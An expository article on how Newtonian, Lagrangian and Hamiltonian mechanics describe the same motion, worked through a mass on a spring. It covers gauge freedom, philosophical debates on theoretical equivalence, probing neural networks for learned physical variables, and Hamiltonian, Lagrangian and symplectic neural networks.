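# Equivalent formulations of physical laws and unfamiliar encodings of them in neural networks

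## What does it mean to describe the same physics in different ways?

Classical mechanics describes how bodies move, such as planets, pendulums, and weights on springs. Isaac Newton wrote its central law in terms of forces. Joseph-Louis Lagrange and William Rowan Hamilton each later recast that law in terms of energy. Physicists now use all three formulations, choosing whichever makes a problem easiest. The formulations use different quantities and equations, but they predict the same motion for ordinary mechanical systems.

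A neural network, a program that adjusts a large set of numbers to fit examples, can learn to predict a physical system very well from data alone. Researchers usually don't specify which formulation or variables it should use, so it may encode a correct law in a form no physicist would recognise. A researcher who looks inside it for forces and finds none could then wrongly conclude that it has learned no physics. A mass on a spring shows how this could happen.

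### One spring, three calculations

A mass m slides on a frictionless table, and a spring joins it to a wall. Let x be its distance from the resting position. The spring pulls back with a force −kx, where k is the stiffness, and Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) gives

ma = −kx.

Suppose a mass of m = 1 kilogram on a spring with k = 4 newtons per metre starts from rest at x = 1 metre. Then a = −4x, so the position is a function whose second derivative is −4 times itself, starting at 1 with zero slope. That function is x = cos 2t. The mass swings between 1 and −1 metres and returns to its starting point every π seconds, about 3.14.

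Lagrange's route has no forces in it. The kinetic energy T is ½mv², here ½v², and the potential energy V stored in the spring is ½kx², here 2x². The Lagrangian is the difference:

L = T − V = ½v² − 2x².

Add up L over the whole of a path and you get a number called the action. The principle behind this formulation is that the real path, compared with others that share its endpoints and its duration, makes the action stationary: a tiny change to the path leaves the action the same, to first order. Sparks (2017), in *B7.1 Classical Mechanics*, a set of Oxford lecture notes, derives from this principle the Euler-Lagrange equation,

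d/dt(∂L/∂v) − ∂L/∂x = 0.

For the spring ∂L/∂v = v and ∂L/∂x = −4x, so a + 4x = 0, which is Newton's equation and has the same solution. The principle also survives a direct check. The mass takes π/4 seconds to travel from x = 1 to x = 0, and along x = cos 2t the action for that stretch is exactly 0. If the mass covered the same ground at constant speed, the action would be about 0.113. (Over longer stretches the real path need not have the lowest action, which is why Sparks thinks "stationary action" a better name than the traditional "least action".)

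Hamilton's route replaces velocity with momentum, p = ∂L/∂v, which here is just mv. The Hamiltonian is the sum of the two energies,

H = T + V = p²/2m + ½kx² = ½p² + 2x²,

and it generates the motion through a pair of equations, dx/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂x. For the spring these become dx/dt = p and dp/dt = −4x. Since H does not depend explicitly on time, its value never changes, and at the moment of release that value is 2. So ½p² + 2x² = 2 throughout. On the first inward swing this gives p = −2√(1 − x²). Putting that into dx/dt = p and integrating gives t = ½ arccos x, which is x = cos 2t once more.

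| Time (s) | x | v | Force | L | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −4 | −2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.540 | −1.683 | −2.161 | 0.832 | 2 |
| 0.785 (π/4) | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.571 (π/2) | −1 | 0 | 4 | −2 | 2 |

North (2019), in *Formulations of Classical Mechanics*, does the same exercise for a pendulum and gets the same equation of motion from all three formulations. The tension in the cord has to be introduced and then set aside in the Newtonian calculation, but it never appears in the Lagrangian one. North doubts the view, found in most textbooks, that the three formulations are notational variants of a single theory.

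### From L to H: the Legendre transform

The step from the Lagrangian to the Hamiltonian is an instance of the Legendre transform, which rewrites a function so that its slope becomes the input. The recipe in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Hamiltonian Dynamics* starts from a function F(v) whose graph always curves the same way. Each slope s = dF/dv then occurs at exactly one v, so the slope can stand in for v without loss. Define

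G(s) = s·v − F(v),

with v rewritten in terms of s. For F = ½mv² the slope is s = mv, so v = s/m and G = s²/m − s²/2m = s²/2m. That is kinetic energy again, now as a function of momentum.

For the spring, p is the slope of L with respect to v, and the Legendre transform gives H = pv − L. The potential energy doesn't contain v, so the transform only flips its sign, which is how T − V becomes T + V. As a check, the table lists pv as 2.832 and L as 0.832 at half a second, so H is 2. A second Legendre transform turns H back into L, so no information is lost.

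The curvature condition is necessary because where the graph of F has a straight stretch, many velocities share one slope, and the momentum no longer fixes the velocity. H is not always the total energy. In Sparks's example of a bead on a hoop that a motor turns at a constant rate, H stays constant but differs from T + V in the sign of one term.

### States and coordinates

The state of a system is a set of quantities that, together with the law, determines its future. For the spring, position and velocity are enough, and so are position and momentum. Position alone is not enough, because at x = 0 the mass might be moving left or right. Phase space is the space of all possible states. For the spring it is a plane, and the motion in the table traces an ellipse that crosses the axes at x = ±1 and p = ±2.

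Nothing makes position and velocity compulsory. In the lecture notes Durham University's *The Hamiltonian formalism*, any parametrisation that fully fixes the future is a valid one. So define u = x + v and w = x − v. A little algebra turns the spring's law into

du/dt = −1.5u − 2.5w,  dw/dt = 2.5u + 1.5w.

Every prediction about the mass still follows, but few physicists would recognize a spring of stiffness 4 at a glance. We can also write x = r cos θ and v = −2r sin θ. The law is then that r stays constant and θ grows by 2 radians each second, with no mention of force or acceleration. A small defect of this version is that θ has no definite value when the mass sits motionless at the centre, just as the angle in ordinary polar coordinates has none at the origin. Sparks regards this as harmless so long as one remembers it.

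How much a change of coordinates alters the equations depends on the formulation. The Euler-Lagrange equation keeps its form under any smooth, invertible change of the position coordinates, whereas Newton's ma = F has its simple form only in Cartesian coordinates. Hamilton's equations keep their form under a wider class of changes, called canonical transformations, which can mix positions with momenta.

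### Gauge freedom

Some changes of description alter the quantities a theory uses but not the motion of the mass. Physicists speak of gauge freedom when a choice in the description changes no measurable quantity. The zero of potential energy is a simple example, since adding 100 to V everywhere does not change the spring's force.

A stranger example comes from the Lagrangian. Take any function f of position and time and add its rate of change, df/dt, to L. Summed over a path, df/dt comes to the value of f at the end minus its value at the start. That is the same number for every path between those endpoints, so it cannot affect which path makes the action stationary. With f = x² the spring's Lagrangian becomes

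L = ½v² − 2x² + 2xv.

The Euler-Lagrange equation becomes a + 2v = −4x + 2v, and the extra terms cancel. In the earlier comparison of paths, both actions drop by 1, to −1 and −0.887. But the momentum changes to ∂L/∂v = v + 2x, so the mass has momentum 2 at the moment of release, even though it is at rest. Anyone trying to identify the momentum in an unfamiliar set of equations would first have to know which Lagrangian they came from.

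Electromagnetism has the best-known case. Instruments can measure the electric field E and the magnetic field B. Physicists often calculate both from two auxiliary quantities, a scalar potential φ and a vector potential A, using

E = −∇φ − ∂A/∂t,  B = ∇ × A.

The electric and magnetic fields stay the same if φ is replaced by φ − ∂λ/∂t and A by A + ∇λ, where λ is any smooth function of position and time. Lecture slides from the University of Rochester (2004) show how the λ terms cancel, and notes from UC San Diego (2012) add that a charged particle's equation of motion is also unchanged. For example, a uniform electric field of strength 3 along the x-axis can be described by φ = −3x with no vector potential, or by φ = 0 with a vector potential of −3t along the x-axis. The potential is constant in time in the first description and grows in magnitude without limit in the second, but a charge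 moves the same way in both.

The two examples are closely related. The Lagrangian of a particle with charge e contains the term −e(φ − v·A), and shifting the potentials adds the total time derivative e·dλ/dt to it. Giaquinta, in *On the dynamical equivalence of Lagrangians*, derives Maxwell's equations, the laws of the electromagnetic field, from this freedom.

### What a network holds

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes the output to the next layer. Training changes the weights a little at a time to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular input are its activations. Roughly speaking, if a network has learned a physical law, the law is in the weights and the current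 state of the physical system is in the activations.

Suppose a network is given only successive positions of the mass and has to predict the next one. It needs something equivalent to velocity, which is not in the data, so it has to compute it. The quantity it computes is a latent variable, which could be v, u, or something with no name.

To test whether a quantity can be read from a network's activations, researchers freeze the network and train a probe, a simple model (often a weighted sum) that predicts the quantity from those activations. The usual score is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does only as well as guessing the average scores 0.

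If the network's latent variables are u and w, a linear probe for position finds x = ½u + ½w, with an R² of 1. A linear probe for the energy, ½v² + 2x², has an R² of 0 if the data contain each state (x, v) as often as its mirror image (−x, −v), because no weighted sum of u and w then predicts the energy better than its average does. Yet u and w determine the energy exactly, and a probe that could square and multiply its inputs would recover it perfectly. A low linear R² can therefore mean either that a quantity is absent from the activations or that they encode it nonlinearly.

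Neural networks can encode the same physics in different coordinates. In *Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders*, Tognaccini, Saetta and Iaccarino (2026) trained autoencoders, networks that compress their input into a few numbers and rebuild it from them, on the air flow around wings. In the simplest case, 55 pressure curves from textbook thin-wing theory, four training runs produced four different pairs of latent variables. Linear probes recovered the wing's angle and curvature from every pair with R² of at least 0.9999, and stretching, shearing and rotating the latent plane matched each pair almost exactly to the coordinates physicists use. In a harder case, with flows that separate from the wing, R² for the wing's thickness fell to between 0.13 and 0.29, though plots of the latent plane still showed the effect of thickness on the point of stall.

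Robotics has similar examples. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a network that predicts the results of pushing a block around a table. It reports that a linear probe read the block's angle less accurately from this network than from an earlier model, while a small nonlinear probe read it more accurately. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) could recover drag from the raw observations but found only a weak linear readout of it in the latent states. That network may have dropped most of the information about drag, but the linear score alone can't establish this.

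A high R² shows that a probe can read a quantity from a network, but it takes controls to show that the quantity is readable because the network learned the dynamics. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) compared networks trained on two-dimensional fluid flow with control networks. One control had learned linear dynamics that no fluid obeys, yet probes read the number of vortices and two measures of swirl from it significantly better than from the network that had learned real flow. A model that was never exposed to motion also scored higher than the flow-trained network.

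### Why training does not favour human variables

The loss compares a network's outputs with data and has no term for the steps in between unless someone adds one. Suppose a network encodes its input into latent variables z and decodes a prediction from them. If we apply any invertible function g to z and have the decoder first undo g, the predictions and the loss stay the same. The spring network can therefore use (x, v), (u, w), or an invertible transformation of either with the same loss.

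Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics*, trained a network on up to 1,000 one-second videos of a real pendulum, keeping another 200 for testing. The network had to find a few numbers that carry as much information as possible about the same numbers a moment later. Any smooth invertible change of these numbers leaves that objective unaffected, which the researchers call gauge freedom, a term from physics. A weak extra term fixes only the numbers' overall scale and centre. The network nevertheless arrived at something close to a textbook picture, with the pendulum's angle running around a ring and its angular velocity running outwards from the middle. The researchers call this unexpected. They used the true angle and velocity only afterwards, to train probes, and for each setting they report the best-scoring of ten runs.

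If the loss does not determine the choice of variables, inductive bias does. This is a learner's tendency to learn some functions rather than others when several fit the data, and it can come from the architecture, the training procedure or an explicit penalty. Martini and colleagues built in two preferences by using the same encoder for past and future frames and by having the network predict a small change to the current state instead of a whole new one. Tognaccini and colleagues penalised large weights in the encoder, so a latent variable of 1,000x incurs a larger penalty than x. Preferences like these may well push a network towards tidy variables, but those may not be the ones taught in a physics course, since the penalty makes no reference to them.

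A method can recover a simple equation without showing what its variable means physically. *Discovering interpretable low-dimensional dynamics using maximum entropy* (2026) gives the example of a substance spreading by diffusion, with a concentration proportional to exp(−x²/t). A single latent variable Z = 1/t describes the whole process and obeys dZ/dt = −Z². Existing methods can recover that equation without revealing that Z is, up to a constant, the inverse of the variance, and so measures how narrow the cloud is. A probe for the variance would show this, but only to someone who had already thought of looking for the variance. Martini and colleagues concede the same limitation for their pendulum, since probes cannot be used as a check when nobody knows the right physical coordinates in advance.

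When two sets of variables and equations look nothing alike, what has to match for them to count as the same law? And if a network encoded a law in a form nobody had written down before, how would anyone recognise it?

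## Are Newtonian, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics one theory?

For a mass on a spring, all three formulations give the same motion, x = cos 2t. Philosophers of physics have argued, especially since 2009, about whether that kind of agreement is enough to make them one theory. They mostly accept the same mathematics but disagree about which parts of it have to match. Anyone who compares a network's equations with a textbook's also has to decide which parts must match.

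### Standards of sameness

The weakest standard in common use is empirical equivalence, which requires that two theories apply to the same situations and predict the same measurements. Weatherall (2018) reports in the survey *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* that philosophers often treat this as a minimum. Some, mostly in the first two thirds of the twentieth century, thought it was also sufficient, because they held that a theory has no content beyond what one can test. A well-known counterexample is Bohmian mechanics, which arguably makes the same predictions as standard quantum mechanics. Few people would call the two the same account of the world, because particles always have definite positions in Bohmian mechanics but not in the standard version.

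Wolf and Read (2023) argue in *Respecting Boundaries* that matching equations of motion don't establish even empirical equivalence, although physicists often infer it from them. The equations leave out what happens at the edges of a system. For example, a fluid that sticks to the wall of a pipe and one that slips along it can obey the same equation in the interior and still flow differently.

Interpretational equivalence is more demanding because it requires two theories to describe the same things, governed by the same laws. The mathematics of Brownian motion, for instance, describes both a pollen grain jostled by a fluid and a stock price. Every theorem still holds when "position" is replaced with "price", but nobody thinks the two uses are the same theory. Comparing the equations alone would not reveal the difference. Weatherall cautions that this standard may only postpone the problem,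 since two interpretations can also be the same idea in different words.

Formal standards of equivalence compare the theories' mathematics. In the 1970s the philosophers Clark Glymour and W. V. Quine proposed that equivalent theories should be translatable into each other, statement by statement, without loss. This standard is difficult to apply to physics, where theories rarely come as axioms in formal logic. The field and potential versions of electromagnetism also fail a strict test of translatability, because gauge freedom means the translation from fields to potentials isn't unique, though physicists use the two versions interchangeably. Weatherall and Hans Halvorson proposed categorical equivalence as a standard that works for such cases.

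### Models and arrows

A category is a collection of objects with arrows between them. For a physical theory, each object is a model, which is a system as the theory describes it, such as the spring with its Lagrangian ½v² − 2x². An arrow from one model to another is a map between their states that preserves whatever structure one regards as essential. The reflection that turns x into −x and v into −v leaves the spring's Lagrangian unchanged, so it is an arrow from the spring to itself. The same reflection is not an arrow for a falling ball, because swapping up and down changes the ball's Lagrangian.

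To compare two theories, we look for a translation that takes models to models and arrows to arrows. Mathematicians call it a functor. It makes the two categories equivalent if it meets two conditions:

- Every model of the second theory is the translation of some model of the first, or has a reversible arrow connecting it to one that is.
- The arrows between any two models match, one for one, the arrows between their translations.

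In physics, the translation must also preserve empirical content. The natural candidate is the Legendre transform, which turns the Lagrangian L into the Hamiltonian H. It takes the spring's Lagrangian to the Hamiltonian ½p² + 2x², and it takes the mirror reflection to the reflection that turns x into −x and p into −p.

The choice of arrows can determine whether two theories come out equivalent. For example, a uniform electric field of strength 3 has one description with a scalar potential and another with a vector potential. Both translate to the same field, which has an arrow to itself. If we draw no arrow between the two descriptions, nothing between them matches the field's arrow, so the theories come out inequivalent. If we count gauge transformations as arrows, the match is restored and Weatherall gets the verdict that physicists expect, which is that the theories are equivalent.

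The standard may be too easy to meet. Weatherall discusses an objection by Laurenz Hudetz, who imagines replacing every model of a theory with a featureless point and then choosing arrows between the points so that the new category matches the original. The result hardly looks like a physical theory. Weatherall replies that a sufficiently rich set of arrows may let one reconstruct what is inside the models, in which case the points weren't featureless. The question is still open.

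### Does the difference between position and momentum matter?

North (2009) argues in *The "Structure" of Physics* that Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics are different theories because their state spaces have different structure. One way to measure a state space's structure is by the changes of description that preserve it, with fewer such changes meaning more structure. The canonical transformations in Hamiltonian mechanics include every change of position coordinates that Lagrangian mechanics allows, and many others.

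For example, we can describe the spring using new coordinates X = p and P = −x. The Hamiltonian becomes ½X² + 2P², and Hamilton's equations give dX/dt = 4P and dP/dt = −X. These equations describe the same motion, but with the old momentum in the role of position. Hamiltonian mechanics therefore doesn't need to specify which coordinate gives the location of the mass, whereas Lagrangian mechanics does. North infers that Hamiltonian mechanics has less structure, and that a realist should take this sparer structure to be that of a classical world. Her later chapter *Classical Mechanics* applies similar reasoning to Newtonian and Lagrangian mechanics and finds that they also differ in structure.

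Swanson and Halvorson (2012), in *On North's "The Structure of Physics"*, raise difficulties for this measure. One is that, for two bodies orbiting each other, some canonical transformations turn a round orbit into an elongated one of the same energy. Those orbits are physically different, so a canonical transformation is not always just a change of description. Barrett, in *Equivalent and Inequivalent Formulations of Classical Mechanics*, objects to reading the world's structure directly off the mathematics. General relativity has two common sign conventions, one with a plus sign for time and minus signs for space, the other reversed, and their mathematical structures do not match. If North's method were right, the two conventions would give rival theories, which is hard to believe.

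Curiel (2011), in *Classical Mechanics Is Lagrangian; It Is Not Hamiltonian*, starts from the same freedom to swap position with momentum and concludes that Hamiltonian mechanics has lost something physical. He begins by noting that hitting a moving object with a stick can abruptly change its velocity but not its position. In equations, an interaction changes dv/dt but doesn't change dx/dt = v. If either of two forces, F₁ or F₂, might act on the object in a given state, the possible rates of change of (x, v) are (v, F₁) and (v, F₂). Their difference is (0, F₂ − F₁), which has no component along x.

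It follows that if pushes alone can take a system from one state to another, the two states have the same position. Pushes therefore sort the states into groups, one for each position, and Curiel uses this to recover the space of positions without assuming it. He then proves that one can write the Euler-Lagrange equation only on a state space with this division into positions and velocities. In Hamiltonian mechanics, physicists have to impose the division by considering only Hamiltonians of a suitable form.

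One of Curiel's examples of an unsuitable Hamiltonian is less strange than he suggests. For a free particle of mass 1, H = ½p² + p gives dx/dt = p + 1, and he objects that the bare number 1 is not a velocity. But adding −v to the free particle's Lagrangian gives this same Hamiltonian, up to a constant. The added term doesn't change the motion, because −v is the rate of change of −x. The 1 is a velocity in whatever units the added term uses.

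This does not undermine Curiel's main point. He and North agree that Hamiltonian mechanics does not distinguish position from momentum. North regards the distinction as surplus, while Curiel regards it as a fact about how classical things interact. If he is right, we need a record of systems being pushed to tell which of a set of unlabelled variables behaves like a position.

### Barrett's three comparisons

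Barrett compares the two formulations only for hyperregular Lagrangians. A Lagrangian is hyperregular if its Legendre transform, which maps velocities to momenta, is smooth, reaches every possible momentum exactly once, and has a smooth inverse. The spring's Lagrangian is hyperregular, because p = mv. The made-up Lagrangian L = eᵛ isn't, because its momentum is also eᵛ, which is never negative, so no velocity gives a momentum of −1.

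Within this class, Barrett tries three ways of specifying what each theory's arrows must preserve.

| Lagrangian arrows preserve | Hamiltonian arrows preserve | Does the Legendre transform give an equivalence? |
|---|---|---|
| the position-velocity division and the value of L | the position-momentum division and the value of H | Yes |
| the position-velocity division and the value of L | areas in phase space and the value of H | No |
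| the position-velocity division and the motion | the position-momentum division and the motion | No |

The positive result supports the textbook view. In the second comparison, Hamiltonian mechanics can use any phase space with a suitable measure of area, including some that don't divide into positions and momenta. A freely spinning rigid body has such a phase space if we ignore its orientation and fix the size of its angular momentum. Its states then form a sphere, and no part of a sphere can serve as an unlimited range of momenta. The second comparison captures North's intuition that Hamiltonian mechanics has less structure.

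Doubling the spring's Lagrangian shows what goes wrong in the third. The new Lagrangian, v² − 4x², gives the same equation of motion, a = −4x. But the momentum is now 2v, and the Hamiltonian is ¼p² + 4x². Its equations are dx/dt = ½p and dp/dt = −8x, whereas the original equations were dx/dt = p and dp/dt = −4x. So the Legendre transform can take two Lagrangians that give the same motion in x and v to Hamiltonians that give different motions in x and p.

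The negative results concern only this translation, though Barrett knows of no other that preserves empirical content in the same way. He concludes that "Hamiltonian mechanics" names several theories, and that we have to pick one before asking what it is equivalent to.

### Gauge theories

Hyperregularity excludes gauge theories, which include some of the most important theories in physics. A hyperregular Lagrangian determines every acceleration given the positions and velocities, but in a gauge theory, the gauge freedom leaves some accelerations undetermined.

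A toy system makes this concrete. Give two beads the Lagrangian

L = ½(v₁ − v₂)² − 2(x₁ − x₂)².

Only the separation between the two positions matters, so we can add the same function of time to both without changing L. The momenta are p₁ = v₁ − v₂ and p₂ = −(v₁ − v₂). Velocities of 3 and 1 give momenta of 2 and −2, and so do velocities of 7 and 5. The momenta add up to zero for any velocities, and physicists call a condition like p₁ + p₂ = 0 a constraint.

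Barrett conjectured that outside the hyperregular class the two formulations would be inequivalent by any reasonable standard. To avoid this inequivalence, Bradley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Mechanics*, restricts each formulation to the states that satisfy all its constraints, then merges states that differ only by a gauge transformation. For the beads, this leaves the separation u and its rate of change, with the Lagrangian ½(du/dt)² − 2u². This is again the Lagrangian of a spring, and it is hyperregular.

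Bradley proves that the reduced Lagrangian and Hamiltonian theories are categorically equivalent for a broad class of gauge theories with "almost regular" Lagrangians. Her result doesn't directly contradict Barrett's conjecture, because she changes the models before comparing them. But it weakens the objection by some physicists and philosophers that the standard Hamiltonian treatment of gauge merges more states than the Lagrangian treatment and so breaks the equivalence. The two treatments agree if one also imposes the constraints on the Lagrangian side.

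She acknowledges that the measure of area on the Lagrangian side comes from the Hamiltonian side, so someone with Curiel's views could object that she has made the theories alike by importing structure. She also acknowledges that general relativity is a harder case, because its Hamiltonian is itself one of the constraints that generate gauge transformations. Merging gauge-related states therefore merges earlier states with later ones, leaving the reduced theory with no meaningful evolution in time.

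### Are Lagrangian systems a subset of Hamiltonian ones?

Hunt, Carcassi and Aidala (2023), in *Hamiltonian Privilege*, accept Barrett's equivalence but still rank Hamiltonian mechanics above Lagrangian mechanics because they consider it more general. They derive both formulations from physical conditions. The first is that giving the state of a whole system is equivalent to giving the states of its smallest parts. A density of parts over the possible states then describes the whole, and phase space needs a measure of area so that this density doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. The second condition is that the present state determines a unique future and a unique past. They argue that the motion then preserves areas, which yields Hamilton's equations.

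Lagrangian mechanics needs a further condition, which they call motion equivalence. It requires that a system's path through ordinary space determine its path through phase space, and vice versa. A photon, treated as a classical particle, violates this condition. All photons travel at the same speed, so two with different momenta can follow the same path. Hamiltonian mechanics can describe these photons but a hyperregular Lagrangian can't, so they argue that Lagrangian systems are a proper subset of Hamiltonian ones. They also argue, against Curiel, that motion equivalence leads to the form of Hamiltonian he thought physicists had to impose by hand.

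The subset claim depends on which systems count as Lagrangian. Hunt and colleagues count only hyperregular ones, because other Lagrangians don't give unique solutions. With L = 0, for example, every path is allowed, whereas H = 0 describes a system in which nothing changes. But the usual Lagrangian of electromagnetism isn't hyperregular either, and Bradley's reduction shows that the missing uniqueness can be harmless gauge freedom. Hunt and colleagues do establish that Hamiltonian mechanics covers cases that hyperregular Lagrangians miss, but their argument is weaker as a ranking of the two formulations as physicists use them.

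### Friction and other forces with no potential

Newton's second law can be used with any force. The basic Lagrangian and Hamiltonian methods start from a potential energy, which some forces don't have. One example is a force in a plane that always pushes anticlockwise around the origin. An object that moves once anticlockwise around a circle centred on the origin gains energy from the force but ends where it started, so no function of position can be its potential energy.

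Friction is an everyday example. Adding a drag of −v to the spring makes its acceleration a = −4x − v, and any patch of states in the plane of x and v then shrinks to about 37 per cent of its area each second. Hamilton's equations preserve areas in phase space, so no Hamiltonian can generate this motion with x and v as its canonical coordinates.

There are ways to extend the other formulations. One is to add the drag as an extra force on the right-hand side of the Euler-Lagrange equation, which amounts to borrowing from Newton. Another is to let the Lagrangian depend on time. The function

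L = eᵗ(½v² − 2x²)

gives exactly a = −4x − v. Its momentum is eᵗv, which drifts further from the ordinary momentum every second, and its Hamiltonian is not the energy of the spring. So the damped spring does have a Hamiltonian form, though not one that many people would recognise from the motion.

Hunt and colleagues set friction aside, saying that a system has unique futures and pasts exactly when it has no dissipation. The damped spring casts doubt on this, because each of its states has exactly one future and one past, yet areas still shrink. Their derivation seems to need the stronger assumption that equal areas contain equal numbers of states at all times.

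### What "the same law" means for a network

Suppose a network predicts the frictionless spring perfectly, and a researcher extracts the function ½p² + 2x² + 100 from it. This is the textbook law if the arrows need only preserve the motion, but not if they must preserve the exact value of H. If the function is instead ½X² + 2P², with momentum in the place of position, it is the same law under canonical transformations, but a different one if position has to remain position, as Curiel would insist.

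The claim that the network has the same law is therefore neither true nor false until someone names a standard of equivalence, but some standards are better than others. Barrett rejects standards that separate theories differing only in a sign convention. Such standards would rule out almost every unfamiliar encoding before anyone had examined it. He also rejects a very permissive view, drawn from Hilary Putnam, on which any two consistent theories would be equivalent. Under that view, even a network that had learned nothing would count as having the same law.

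The right standard of equivalence depends on the claim. Empirical equivalence is enough to claim that a network predicts a spring's motion as well as Newton's law does, provided one states the range of conditions. A network trained on half-second clips could match the frictionless law within measurement error over half a second but predict badly over an hour. To claim that a network has learned Hamiltonian mechanics, one would also have to find variables inside it that pair up as canonical coordinates, and a function of them that generates the motion.

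## What happens when a formulation is built into the network?

Since 2019, researchers have designed networks whose predictions must obey Hamilton's equations or the Euler-Lagrange equation, whatever their weights. The designer chooses the formulation, and the network learns a particular Hamiltonian or Lagrangian during training. It is therefore clear where in the network the law is stored, but the learned function is often different from the one in the textbook.

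### Learning one function and taking its slopes

An ordinary network for the spring takes in x and p and outputs two numbers, dx/dt and dp/dt, with nothing to tie them together. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, had the network output a single number instead and treated it as H. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The network takes in x and p and computes H.
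2. Software differentiates H with respect to each input.
3. Hamilton's equations turn the two slopes into a prediction, dx/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂x.
4. The loss compares this prediction with the observed rates of change, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it.

At the moment of release, x = 1 and p = 0, and the true rates of change of x and p are 0 and −4. A half-trained network might have learned H = ½p² + x². The slopes of this H give rates of 0 and −2, so training steepens H in the x direction. The training data don't include the energy, and the loss depends only on the slopes of H, so the network can learn H only up to an added constant. Greydanus and colleagues found such an offset.

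To predict a trajectory, a numerical integrator follows the predicted rates in small steps. Apart from the integrator's own errors, the learned H stays constant along the way, because its rate of change is

(∂H/∂x)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂x) = 0.

This is true of any function H, including a badly wrong one.

In the original tests, the baseline was an ordinary network that output the rates directly. For two bodies orbiting each other, the mean squared error in energy was 0.063 for the baseline and 0.000039 for the Hamiltonian network. On a simulated spring, the two had almost the same test loss, but the energy error was 0.17 for the baseline and 0.00038 for the Hamiltonian network. The results were more mixed for a real pendulum with a little friction. The Hamiltonian network kept the energy roughly constant while the real pendulum was losing it, and its test loss was nearly three times the baseline's.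 This design needs a separate term for friction. Both networks performed poorly on three bodies.

### Why position and velocity are not always enough

Hamilton's equations take their standard form only in canonical coordinates, so a Hamiltonian network needs the right momentum as an input. For a 1-kilogram mass on a spring that is easy, because the momentum equals the velocity. It is harder for a particle moving at close to the speed of light. In units where the particle's mass and the speed of light are both 1, its momentum is

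p = v/√(1 − v²).

A velocity of 0.6 gives a momentum of 0.75, and a velocity of 0.99 gives about 7. A constant force g raises the momentum at a steady rate, dp/dt = g, but the velocity levels off, with dv/dt = g(1 − v²)^(3/2).

Suppose we give a Hamiltonian network x and v and let it treat v as the momentum. It then needs a function H(x, v) with

∂H/∂v = v and −∂H/∂x = g(1 − v²)^(3/2).

Differentiating the first equation with respect to x gives a mixed second derivative of 0. Differentiating the second with respect to v gives 3gv√(1 − v²). The order of differentiation doesn't matter for a smooth function, so these should be equal, but they are equal only when the particle is at rest. No such H therefore exists, and more training can't help. With x and p as the inputs, H = √(1 + p²) − gx works exactly.

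Cranmer, Greydanus and colleagues ran this test in *Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2020). The Hamiltonian network failed when given position and velocity but succeeded when given canonical coordinates. The formulas printed in their paper differ from the standard ones used here, but the difficulty is the same. According to *Learning Hamiltonian Dynamics at Scale* (2025), most Hamiltonian networks still assume the canonical form.

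Image data don't include momentum values. Greydanus and colleagues trained an autoencoder with two latent variables on frames of a simulated pendulum, and a Hamiltonian network on those latent variables. They also added a loss term that pushed one latent variable to track the frame-to-frame change in the other. The resulting latent space looked much like the pendulum's true phase space, but the added loss term favored that structure.

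### Solving for acceleration

A Lagrangian network avoids the problem because it takes in positions and velocities and outputs L. The chain rule expands the Euler-Lagrange equation into

(∂²L/∂v²)a + (∂²L/∂x∂v)v = ∂L/∂x,

and solving for the acceleration gives

a = (∂L/∂x − (∂²L/∂x∂v)v) / (∂²L/∂v²).

For the spring's textbook Lagrangian, ∂²L/∂v² is 1, the mixed derivative is 0 and ∂L/∂x is −4x, so a = −4x. In a system with several coordinates, ∂²L/∂v² is a matrix with a row and a column for each velocity, and multiplying by its inverse replaces the division. The loss measures how far the computed acceleration is from the observed one.

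A Lagrangian network does not need to be given momentum, since momentum is ∂L/∂v. Cranmer and colleagues' Lagrangian network learned the relativistic particle from position and velocity as accurately as the Hamiltonian network did from canonical coordinates. They also trained a Lagrangian network and an ordinary one on 600,000 random states of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another. The two reached nearly the same loss, but over rollouts of 100 steps the ordinary network's energy was off by an average of 8 per cent of the maximum potential energy, compared with 0.4 per cent for the Lagrangian network.

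This approach takes more computation, because the work of inverting the matrix grows with the cube of the number of coordinates. It also relies on second derivatives, so it can't use the ReLU, one of the most common nonlinear functions in neural networks, which consists of two straight lines and so has a second derivative of zero.

### Building the structure into each step

Hamiltonian and Lagrangian networks both output rates of change, and the integrator that turns these into motion can spoil the structure. Take the spring with steps of 0.1 seconds. The simplest rule updates x and p together from their old values, and it increases the energy by 4 per cent at every step, or about fiftyfold over 100 steps. A small change fixes this. Update the momentum first, then use the new momentum to update the position:

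p_new = p − 0.4x,  x_new = x + 0.1p_new.

Each of these updates is a shear. It slides the points of phase space parallel to one axis, by a distance that depends only on the other coordinate, like cards sliding over each other when a deck is pushed sideways. Shears preserve area, and so does any sequence of them. Steps that preserve area, or its counterpart for systems with more coordinates, are called symplectic. The spring's energy, which starts at 2, now stays between about 1.8 and 2.2 forever. The rule exactly conserves a slightly altered energy, ½p² + 2x² − 0.2xp.

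Such a compromise is unavoidable. *Symplectic Neural Networks for Learning Non-Separable Hamiltonians* (2026) cites a theorem that a rule with a fixed time step cannot preserve both the energy and the symplectic structure unless it gives the exact solution. Non-symplectic rules can be more accurate over a few steps, but their energy error typically grows in proportion to time. *Learning Hamiltonians from Trajectory Data with Kernel Methods* (2026) explains that this is why a symplectic rule that is less accurate at first eventually becomes more accurate.

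In *SympNets*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built a network whose layers are shears. Each layer changes the momenta by a learned function of the positions, or the positions by a learned function of the momenta, and together the layers advance the system by one time step. They proved that, with enough layers, such a network can approximate any smooth symplectic map on a bounded region to any accuracy.

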